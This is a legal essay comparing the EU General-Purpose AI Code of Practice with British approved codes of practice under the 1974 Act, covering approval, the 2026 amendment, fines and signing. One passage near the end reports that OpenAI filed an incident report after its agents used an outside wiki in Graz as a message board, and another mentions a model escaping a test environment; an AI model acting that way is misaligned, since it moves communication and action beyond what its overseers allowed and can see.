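# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice compared with British approved codes of practice

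## The two codes and the duties behind them

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary code for companies that offer large, versatile AI models in the European Union. Independent experts drafted it, and it came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later endorsed it, and companies that sign it can now use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. British approved codes of practice (approved codes, or ACOPs) serve a comparable purpose in workplace safety and are much older. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, approves them under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (the 1974 Act).

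Nobody has to follow either kind of code. In both systems the legislature sets a broad duty, a code fills in the practical detail, and a company may meet the duty another way. HSE (2024), in its statement on the legal status of its codes, says firms "may use alternative methods", and the AI Act refers to "alternative adequate means". Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that the Act still binds AI companies that decline to sign, but they may report a different way of complying.

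This design is attractive because a broad duty seldom needs updating, and a regulator can revise a code without going back to parliament. The difficulty is deciding how much legal weight to give a code that nobody has to follow. British courts have had half a century to work on that problem, but the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models dates only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

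### British safety duties and the codes beneath them

Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. It mentions safe equipment and ways of working, safe handling of substances, training and supervision, and a safe workplace with safe ways in and out. Section 3 extends protection to people outside the workforce whom the business may affect, such as customers, contractors on site or the neighbours of a chemical plant. Neither section sets specific figures, such as a temperature or the height of a guard rail. Both require the employer to do these things only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

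The accepted reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take, and may leave it out only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a warehouse where forklift trucks and staff on foot share an aisle, a truck could kill somebody, and barriers with a marked walkway cost a few thousand pounds, so the employer has to install them. Rebuilding the warehouse so that trucks and people never share a floor might cut the risk a little further but would cost millions, so the employer can lawfully decline. Whether the employer must adopt measures between those two, such as speed limiters, proximity alarms or a one-way system, is open to argument. Elliott and Appleby, writing about the phrase in a British safety magazine, treat the question of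 how safe is "safe enough" as central to the whole system.

An approved code settles part of that argument in advance, which is close to what the Robens Committee intended. The committee, chaired by Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, reported in 1972 on safety law that had developed industry by industry, with separate statutes and inspectorates for factories, mines, farms and offices. It concluded that there was too much law. Detailed regulations dated quickly and took years to amend, millions of workers were not covered by any statute, and managers were encouraged to see safety as the inspector's business. The committee wanted one Act with general duties, fewer regulations, and codes that industry would play a large part in writing. Section 1(2) of the 1974 Act still reflects this thinking, providing for the older laws to be "progressively replaced by a system of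 regulations and approved codes of practice".

Deaths at work in Britain fell from more than 650 a year when the Act became law to fewer than 200 by the time Elliott and Appleby wrote. They attribute much of the fall to the Act but accept that other trends may have contributed. Britain also closed most of its mines and much of its heavy industry in those decades, so the figures cannot show how much of the fall was due to the Act, let alone the codes.

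Under the general duties the system has three layers:

- **Regulations.** The Secretary of State makes them under section 15 of the 1974 Act. They are law, and breaking them is normally an offence.
- **Approved codes.** HSE approves them under section 16 to give "practical guidance" on the general duties and the regulations. Departing from one is no offence in itself, though it can count heavily against a defendant at trial.
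- **Guidance.** HSE issues this on its own account. A firm that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply, but guidance lacks the special status in court that an approved code has.

The approved code on legionella, L8, shows how statutory duties, regulations, approved codes and guidance fit together. Legionella bacteria breed in lukewarm water and cause a dangerous form of pneumonia, so the risk in a hotel with old pipework and many showers falls under section 3 as well as section 2. Regulations on hazardous substances require the hotel to assess and control the exposure. L8 describes how to do that for a water system by assessing the risk, putting a competent person in charge, writing down a scheme of control and keeping records. Separate technical guidance specifies the temperatures at which to store and circulate hot water. In the 1990s the Health and Safety Commission, which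 then sat above HSE, acknowledged that many businesses wrongly treated guidance as compulsory and that few understood the limited role of approved codes.

### The EU duties on the most capable models

The AI Act applies to providers, which here means companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows this rule in Article 2. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The models behind the well-known chatbots are examples.

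Because "a wide range" is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines use a proxy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that exceeds this threshold but only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather does not qualify. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties under Article 53, chiefly to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases.

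Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale. The Act again uses computing power as a proxy for capability. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models, is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. It may contest the classification with benchmark results or other evidence, but the duties stay in force while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can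 also designate a model below the threshold. Another company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original computing power becomes a provider itself and takes on the full set of duties.

Article 55 contains four of these systemic-risk duties. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
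2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

They have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 is worded much like section 2 of the 1974 Act, since "adequate" security is about as vague as a "safe" workplace. But Article 55 has no equivalent of "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it does not expressly provide for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it would prevent. The Code adds a narrower principle of proportionality, under which the depth of scrutiny should match the size of the risk and small companies may use simpler procedures.

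### What the Code contains

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters help all providers meet their duties under Article 53. The Transparency chapter centres on a standard form for documenting a model, which providers keep for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Safety and Security chapter covers the Article 55 duties, which apply only to the few companies with systemic-risk models.

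That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, consists of ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. A signatory, meaning a provider that has signed, undertakes to:

1. write, apply and update a Safety and Security Framework, its standing procedure for systemic risk;
2. identify the systemic risks of each model, always including four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people;
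3. analyse each risk through model evaluations, scenarios, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release;
4. decide by criteria fixed in advance whether the risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are;
5. build in safety measures that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, for instance by filtering training data or limiting early access to vetted users;
6. protect the model from theft and leaks, at least against insiders and against an outside group on the scale of ten professionals with up to €1 million to spend;
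7. send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, a Safety and Security Model Report on each model;
8. assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, with the staff, money and computing power to match;
9. report serious incidents, with a first report due within two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm;
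10. keep records of all this and, where the risks call for it, publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports.

Most of the detail is in two documents. In one, the Framework, the provider describes how it assesses and reduces risk and sets "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can guide a novice through a step that now requires a trained specialist. At least one tier must be higher than any the current model has reached. The provider lists the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. It also records who in the company is responsible for which risk, when during development it will run quick extra tests, and whether outsiders such as governments have any say in the decision to proceed. The provider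 sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the Framework and reassesses the Framework at least once a year.

The Model Report applies that procedure to a particular model, and the AI Office should normally have it by the time the model goes on the market. Its core is an argument. The provider justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, states the safety margin it has allowed, and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The supporting material is extensive:

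- a description of the model, its training and its intended behaviour, down to the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that the AI Office can look past the scores;
- the safeguards in place and their known limits;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or the reasons for having used none;
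- an outline of how the provider means to develop the model over the next six months.

The provider updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, their capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter sets a minimum standard well beyond what the industry was then doing. That is true of the procedures it requires, but it commits signatories to very little on how much risk society should accept. Each provider sets its own risk tiers, decides which risks are acceptable and defends the choice to the AI Office. Approved codes tend to be more concrete, and HSE describes them as giving "preferred or recommended methods". A safety inspector can often check a workplace against the relevant page of an approved code, whereas an official who finds a provider's tiers too lax has to argue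 from the provider's own reasoning, from words such as "appropriate", or from Article 55 itself.

### Criminal courts and Commission decisions

A breach of section 2 or section 3 of the 1974 Act is a crime. HSE prosecutes in England and Wales, and the public prosecutor does in Scotland. HSE can order an employer to make improvements or stop dangerous work, but only a criminal court can convict or sentence anyone, and many of the serious cases are heard with a jury. The fine has no upper limit, and since 2009 individuals have also faced up to two years in prison for most of these offences.

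The Commission, rather than a criminal court, enforces Article 55. Recital 31 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment of the AI Act, restates that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand information, require a provider to reduce a risk, and order a recall. Under Article 101(1) of the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion, the ceiling is €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. A provider that disagrees with the decision can go to the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission therefore both investigates and decides,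 and a judge sees the case only if the provider brings it. In Britain, an independent court decides from the start whether there was an offence.

The two procedures also differ in who has to prove what. The burden of proof determines which side must establish a disputed point, and so which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. In a British criminal trial, the prosecution normally bears the burden, and the court must be sure of guilt or, in the older phrase, satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. Where a statute puts the burden on the accused, the standard is lower, and they must show only that the point is more likely than not to be true (the balance of probabilities).

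*Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* contains a reverse burden of this kind. An employer accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In the warehouse, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the trucks exposed staff to a risk. The employer would then have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that further precautions would have been out of proportion to the risk. When an MP proposed moving this burden to the prosecution, the employment minister Harold Walker refused because defendants will already have considered what was practicable as part of their statutory duty (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975). The rule is in tension with the presumption of innocence, and lower courts disagreed about it until the Court of Appeal upheld it in *Davies v Health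 and Safety Executive* in December 2002. *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, by the law firm CMS, treats that ruling as having settled the matter.

In EU proceedings that can end in a fine, the Commission generally bears the burden of proving the infringement. The EU courts require precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt, although they do not use the phrase "reasonable doubt". The AI Act has no equivalent of section 40 requiring a provider to prove that it could have done no more. It does presume that the systemic-risk duties apply to a model above the 10²⁵ threshold unless the provider shows otherwise, but the Commission must still prove that the provider broke those duties.

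## Checking who approved a code and what standing it has

Before advising a client to rely on a code, a lawyer has to establish whether the right authority has approved it, which legal duties it serves and who can change it. In Britain, the lawyer can find all of this in one section of the 1974 Act and a short written notice. In the EU, the Code's standing was uncertain for a year after it came out, because the AI Act attached consequences to an "approved" code without making clear what counted as approval. The EU removed most of that uncertainty when it amended the AI Act in July 2026.

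### How HSE approves a British code

Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE may approve any code that it considers suitable, whether or not it wrote the code itself. Suppose a trade association of warehouse operators drafts one on keeping forklift trucks away from people on foot. It becomes an approved code as follows:

1. HSE consults the government departments and other bodies that it considers appropriate, as well as any that the Secretary of State has directed it to consult.
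2. HSE then asks the Secretary of State for consent, without which it cannot approve the code.
3. HSE approves the code and issues a written notice. The notice identifies the code, gives the date on which the approval takes effect and specifies the legal provisions for which HSE has approved it.

A code has special status in court only for the provisions that its notice specifies, so the notice is the document to check. If the notice for the warehouse code lists section 2, which protects employees, but not section 3, which protects other people, the code has that status in a prosecution over an injured packer but not in one over an injured delivery driver from another firm. The approval must also have been in force at the time of the alleged offence. Approval is easy to prove because, under section 17(3), a court accepts a document that appears to be an HSE notice as genuine unless someone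 proves that it is not.

HSE can also approve part of a code. If it finds the association's chapter on speed limiters too weak, it can approve only the other chapters.

HSE may revise its own codes "from time to time" and may approve revisions to codes that others wrote, but each revision, like the original approval, needs consultation, ministerial consent and a new notice. If the trade association rewrites its code without HSE's approval, the new text has no special status. To withdraw approval, HSE must consult, obtain consent and issue a notice giving the date on which the approval ends. Older codes may carry the name of the Health and Safety Commission, because HSE took over the power of approval only on 1 April 2008.

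### How thirteen experts drafted the EU Code

Negotiators added codes of practice for general-purpose models to the AI Act in the closing talks, which have no public record. Neither the Council, where the member states' governments sit, nor the European Parliament had proposed them. According to Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired one of the drafting groups and was responsible for the copyright rules, the idea apparently came from an informal paper of November 2023. The French, German and Italian governments used that paper to oppose "un-tested norms" for these models and ask for "mandatory self-regulation".

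Article 56 of the AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes but contains little on who should write them. It mentions independent experts only among the groups that "may support the process", but the AI Office appointed thirteen of them as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. They were unpaid, and most belonged to institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa. Only those responsible for copyright were lawyers.

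The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting two months later. The experts published a first draft of 36 pages on 14 November 2024 and a second of 66 pages on 19 December. The third draft, published as four documents on 11 March 2025, contained sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk. The experts cut these to ten in the final version. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

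Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, whereas most other participants met the chairs live only in four plenary sessions, where few could speak. This unequal access drew criticism, but Peukert defends it because only providers have duties under these articles, only they can sign the code, and they know the technology best. Article 56 partly supports him, since it lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting, while civil society, academics and other groups may only support the process. His argument is stronger for consultation on technical feasibility than for decisions about how much risk is acceptable, because providers have an obvious interest in the outcome of those decisions.

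The chairs did not need anyone's agreement to adopt a measure, and Peukert reports that they adopted rules that most participants opposed. A committee that writes a European technical standard, by contrast, has to seek consensus. Peukert knows of no other non-legislative EU instrument whose drafting went to outside experts in this way. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months. In its press release of 10 July, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission said it had "received" the final version, a word that kept some distance between the Commission and the text.

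### The adequacy assessments of August 2025

Publication gave the Code no legal effect. Article 56(6), as it then stood, required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish this adequacy assessment. Under a definition in the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces beside the old text, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the Commission issued the opinion on adequacy.

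Both assessments came out on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code and one day before the duties began to apply. The Commission concluded that the Code met the requirements of Article 56(6) and contributed to the proper application of the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The Commission also noted that the Board would publish its own assessment and that the Code could still be monitored and adapted.

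A lawyer should still check that the Code covers the relevant duty. No chapter covers the duty in Article 53 to publish a summary of the training data, although Article 56 lists that summary among the subjects for a code. The AI Office wrote a separate template for the summary, which every provider must fill in, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes the Commission's opinion as confirming that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. A provider that took this to mean the Code covers all of Article 53 would miss the duty to publish the summary.

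### What counted as approval before July 2026

Article 55(2) requires providers of systemic-risk models to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance if they neither adhere to "an approved code of practice" nor comply with a harmonised standard. Providers therefore needed to know whether the Code was approved, but Peukert found that the Act gave no clear answer.

The original Article 56(6) contained both an adequacy assessment and a procedure for the Commission to "approve" a code and give it "general validity within the Union" by an implementing act. An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power in existing legislation. This one would have needed the examination procedure, in which a committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft. The word "approve" appeared only in the provision on implementing acts. On a literal reading,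 therefore, the assessments of August 2025 did not approve the Code, and a company that signed it and followed every measure would still have had to justify its methods as an alternative.

Practitioners were unsure which procedure mattered. A law-firm note on LexBlog in July 2025 predicted that the AI Office and the Board might approve the Code "via an adequacy decision" and that the Commission would then adopt it by implementing act. The Commission had itself suggested in a Q&A that adherence would become a means of demonstrating compliance once an implementing act approved the Code. But eight days after the Code came out, the Commission said in its guidelines on general-purpose models that a favourable adequacy assessment was enough. Its FAQ for signatories now contains the same rule.

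Peukert reached the same conclusion, though he conceded that the wording pointed the other way. He relied partly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which seems to have influenced the drafting of Article 56. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority approves an industry code, and the Commission may later give the approved code general validity. Peukert also argued from the structure of Article 56(6). An adequacy assessment is a fairly light procedure, which suits the modest effect of letting signatories use the Code as evidence. General validity would have had much larger consequences, so it made sense to require a formal act for it.

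The structural argument is stronger than the comparison with the GDPR, because the GDPR uses "approve" for the earlier, lighter step, while the AI Act used it for the later one. Someone defending the literal reading could argue that the legislature knew the GDPR's wording and chose to depart from it. But the literal reading would have prevented the Commission from giving signatories any benefit without also giving the Code general validity. It is hard to believe that the legislature wanted that for a voluntary code.

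### What general validity would have meant

The Act did not define general validity. Peukert thought that a code with this status would remain a means of demonstrating compliance but would become the only one, so even a provider that refused to sign would have to measure itself against the Code. Because this effect would be so far-reaching, he thought the Commission should grant general validity only if the Code had demonstrably improved compliance with the Act and no adequate alternative had emerged.

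*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, reads general validity in a similar way but draws on German labour law. In Germany the state can extend a collective labour agreement to every employer in a sector, so that firms outside the agreement do not gain an advantage over those inside. General validity might likewise have made the Code an enforceable standard for all providers. The analysis also considers a weaker meaning, taken from the GDPR, under which general validity extends a code across the whole Union. That extension is useful under the GDPR, which national authorities enforce, but it would have added little to a code for general-purpose models, which the Commission alone supervises. The analysis still accepts both meanings as defensible.

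Peukert's reading and the German comparison differ little in practice. On either view, a laboratory with its own method of testing for biological-weapons risk could not have used it in place of the Code's. HSE has never had the power to remove an employer's choice of method through an approved code. The British government has to make regulations to do that.

### The amendment of July 2026

The Commission never gave the Code general validity, and it lost the power to do so on 27 July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) took effect. This was six days before the Commission could begin to fine providers of general-purpose models. The Parliament had adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June, and the Council decision followed on 29 June.

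The regulation replaced Article 56(6). The Commission now assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes its assessment. The provision on approval by implementing act has been removed. The Board, which used to make the assessment jointly with the AI Office, now has the lesser role of advising the Commission. The new wording should also change the order of events, because the Board has to give its opinion before the Commission can take account of it. The Commission's 2025 opinion referred to a Board assessment still to come. On 8 July 2026, shortly before the amendment took effect, the Commission gave its opinion on a separate code for labelling AI-generated content, and the Board gave its own the next day, according to MLGTS, a Portuguese law firm.

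Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation explains why an implementing act to approve codes of practice was unnecessary. The EU wanted to make implementation easier and to keep implementing acts only where strictly necessary. Codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, the advantage in proof that a harmonised standard gives to those who follow it. Under the recital, providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. The recital also contradicts *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, which claims that a favourable adequacy decision would have allowed signatories to use their adherence as a presumption of conformity.

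The recital supports the meaning of "approved" that Peukert had argued for. It does not settle the point entirely, because recitals have no binding force of their own and the legislature left the phrase "approved code of practice" in Article 55(2) unchanged. However, Article 56 no longer provides for any other kind of approval. Unless the phrase has become meaningless, it must refer to a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Code should qualify under either version of Article 56(6), because the Commission and the Board both assessed it favourably in 2025.

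The recital also appears to contain a mistake. It refers to providers relying on codes under "Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)", but Article 54 covers the representatives that providers from outside the EU must appoint. The drafters almost certainly meant Article 55(2), which lets providers rely on codes for the systemic-risk duties. A company could argue that the recital, as printed, supports reliance on the Transparency and Copyright chapters but not on the Safety and Security chapter. The argument would probably fail, because the new Article 56(6) requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover Article 55, and that assessment would have little purpose if providers could not rely on the result. A lawyer advising on the Safety and Security chapter should still cite Article 55(2) directly.

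### Binding rules if the Commission finds the Code inadequate

The amendment left in place the Commission's power under Article 56(9) to adopt binding "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act. The Commission could have used this power if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, but the experts finished about three weeks before that date. The remaining ground is a finding that the Code is inadequate, and even then the Commission may choose not to act. Unlike the Code, common rules would apply to every provider, including those that had not signed it.

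Peukert sees the power as a strong incentive for providers to help write a workable code, because the Commission's own rules could be much more burdensome. Now that the Code exists, it matters more in practice whether the Commission could change its assessment. Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring and evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives. If the next generation of models had dangerous capabilities that the Code's measures did not address, the Commission could presumably publish a new assessment finding the Code inadequate and propose common rules. The Act does not set out this procedure, and a provider that had invested heavily in following the Code might challenge its use.

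Paragraph 9 still refers to a finding by "the AI Office", although the rewritten paragraph 6 gives the assessment to the Commission. This makes no legal difference, because the Act treats the AI Office as the Commission. The legislature appears to have kept the fallback power deliberately, since it included the same power in the new Article 50(7), which governs the code on AI-generated content. Keeping the power also fits the reasoning in recital 41, because providers can rely on an adequate code without an implementing act but have no common method if the code is inadequate.

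The Commission can no longer make a code compulsory, but it can replace an inadequate one with compulsory rules. In Britain, the Secretary of State can make regulations whether or not an approved code on the subject has failed.

### How the Code can change

Article 56(8) tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating reviews of the Code, particularly as technical standards emerge. The Commission has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The AI Office may also propose updates in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the Act.

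A revised British code replaces the old one for everybody from the date in HSE's notice. The Commission, by contrast, will share any updated text of the Code with the signatories and invite them to sign again, so a provider that objects to a new measure can decline. It is unclear whether that provider could then keep relying on the 2025 text, but it probably could for as long as the adequacy assessment of that text stood. By the same logic, the new text would need its own assessment. But Article 56 has no equivalent of section 16's consultation, consent and dated notice for withdrawing an assessment, so a lawyer would want an answer from the AI Office in writing.

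A commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu called for the Commission to publish an updating procedure together with the Code. It recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with input from independent experts, and emergency updates that could take effect at once in very rare cases. Regular reviews fit the present system well. Emergency updates would be harder to introduce because a signatory has accepted only the text it signed, so the AI Office would need signatories to agree in advance to later changes. For now, the AI Office has the quicker option of issuing guidance on concepts in the Code, which does not need signatories' consent. Guidance on a word such as "appropriate" could matter as much as a new measure.

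The Code may also lose its role without anyone revising it, because providers can rely on it only "until a harmonised standard is published". When Peukert wrote, the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models, so he did not expect one soon.

### Who is responsible for the text

HSE needs the Secretary of State's consent to approve a code, so a minister shares responsibility for every approved code. Section 16 does not give Parliament a vote on the text, but MPs can ask the minister why a code contains a provision and whether the government intends to change it. They can do this even when a trade association wrote the code, because HSE approved it with the minister's consent.

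Responsibility for the EU Code is harder to assign. The experts drafted it, providers decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board assessed it. Peukert points out that nobody held a formal vote and that no single actor controlled all these steps. He also doubts that the steps were as separate as they appear. The AI Office chose the experts, organised the drafting and gave legal advice throughout. He believes the final text already reflected what the main participants would and would not accept, and argues that the signatures and assessments could not otherwise have followed within three weeks.

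A critic might think the Code's standard for protecting models from theft is too low because it assumes outside attackers with no more than €1 million to spend. The independent experts who wrote that figure hold no office in which anyone can question them about it. The Commission can reply that it only assessed whether the experts' text was adequate, and providers can say they only signed what they were offered.

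Wide participation makes up for some of this. The chairs consulted members of the European Parliament on every draft, and the leading members on the AI Act described the final version as a compromise that kept "core protections". Peukert himself regards the favourable assessments by the Commission and the Board as the Code's strongest source of legitimacy. Since July 2026 the Commission has had sole responsibility for that assessment, so it is clear who must defend a finding that a code is adequate. The reasons for individual measures may stay unclear for longer, because every chair signed a confidentiality declaration that forbids disclosing drafting details before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

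## Deciding whether to sign the EU Code

Nobody signs a British approved code. Once HSE's notice takes effect, a criminal court can take the code into account against any duty holder it concerns, meaning anyone with a duty under the 1974 Act or its regulations. The managers of a warehouse may never have heard of the code on forklift trucks, but it still counts at their trial. A British lawyer therefore advises only on whether the client should follow the code.

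Providers join the EU Code by signing it, so a provider first has to decide whether to sign. A provider has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 either way, but signing affects how it shows that it meets them and how much checking it should expect.

### How a provider signs

The provider completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. In its FAQ for signatories, the European Commission asks that someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, sign the form. The Commission wanted existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 so that it would know who intended to follow the Code when the duties began to apply on 2 August. But it set no deadline, and a company can still sign, even if it has not yet released a general-purpose model.

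Someone who can bind the company must sign the form, but signing has only a modest legal effect. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere". Breaking a measure of the Code is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act. A fine requires a breach of the Act, such as inadequate security under Article 55 or a misleading answer to a request for information.

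### What a signatory gains

The main benefit of signing is a narrower inquiry by the Commission, which promises in its FAQ that enforcement for providers who adhere to the Code will focus on monitoring that adherence. For example, an official checking whether a signatory protects its model well enough against theft can start from the Code's security commitment and see whether the company has done what it describes. If the provider follows no such code, the two sides must first settle what "adequate" security means. Signatories therefore know roughly what officials will ask, which is what the Commission means when it offers providers "greater predictability" and less administrative work.

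The FAQ also offers signatories "increased trust" from the Commission and others, because they are open about the measures they take. This is hard to rely on, because the FAQ does not commit the Commission to fewer inspections or a lighter response to a breach. A signatory that felt the Commission trusted it too little would have no definite grounds for complaint.

Signatories had a more concrete advantage in the first year. According to the FAQ, some measures take time to implement, such as the Code's cybersecurity measures. If a signatory did not implement everything at once, the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat it as having broken its commitments, but would assume good faith and help it catch up. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office would work closely with providers during that year, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code.

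Non-signatories were safe from fines that year too, because the Commission's power to fine had not yet begun. The main benefit of signing was that the AI Office would judge unfinished work more leniently. The FAQ justifies this leniency by the Code's recent publication but gives no end date for it. By December 2026 the Code was seventeen months old, so a company that had signed at the start would struggle to use that argument. A company that first signed in 2027 would have a better case for leniency, though the FAQ does not clearly promise it.

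Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's page on the Code. Much of the Safety and Security chapter is open to interpretation, so early discussion in the taskforce of what the AI Office expects could help a provider more than the promise of trust.

### How a signature could affect a fine

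Article 101(1) requires the Commission, when it sets a fine, to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and to take account of commitments the provider has made in a code of practice. The obvious purpose is to give signatories some credit, but the wording does not require a lower fine. The Commission could argue that a provider which committed to a measure and then ignored it knew exactly what it should have done, and deserves less leniency than one that misread a vague duty.

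Signing the Code does not change the maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. If the Commission thought €10 million was the right fine for this provider before considering its commitments, it could reduce the fine because the provider had signed the Code and kept to most of it. The Act has no scale for the reduction, which could be small.

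A provider that refuses the Code may still get a reduced fine later, because the same sentence of Article 101(1) also covers commitments under Article 93(3). A provider offers these commitments once the Commission is already considering action against it, so it negotiates under pressure. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a structured dialogue normally comes before an order to restrict or recall a model. The provider can propose its own remedies in that dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding.

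### What a signatory takes on

The Commission publishes the names of signatories, so customers, journalists, competitors and a company's own staff can compare its conduct with the text it signed. In August 2026 the AI Office opened a tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for firms that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Both are for reporting breaches of the AI Act by signatories and non-signatories alike. But an engineer who knows that the company has skipped a numbered measure in the Code can write a complaint more easily than one who only thinks its security is inadequate.

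A signatory with a systemic-risk model also sends the AI Office its Framework and its Model Reports, including the known limits of its safeguards. The AI Office can later compare those documents with what happened. A company that described its test environment as secure should expect questions if a model gets out of it.

The Code is also more exact than the Act in places. Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay", while the Code sets signatories a fixed deadline for each category of harm. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI, a signatory, had filed a report after its agents used an outside wiki in Graz as a message board. Cornelißen notes that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. If the incident fell into one of the Code's categories, that date would show whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

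Some undertakings also turn out to be more demanding than they first appear. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. More than a year after the first companies signed, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret it. The study distinguishes four responsibilities:

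- overseeing risk;
- owning it, which makes particular managers answerable for it;
- supporting and monitoring the managers who own it;
- providing assurance, which means checking that the system works.

The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist. It is not part of the Code and does not bind signatories, but a company whose arrangements look nothing like the checklist should expect questions about them. A provider deciding whether to sign should therefore allow for the work that later interpretations of the Code may require, as well as the work its current text requires.

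### Signing one chapter and withdrawing

A provider can sign only some chapters of the Code. It then loses the benefits of signing for the duties covered by the other chapters, and must show in another way that it meets them. For example, a company might sign the Safety and Security chapter but reject the Copyright chapter because it disagrees with the rules on collecting training data from websites. It could rely on the Code for its systemic-risk duties but would have to defend its own copyright policy.

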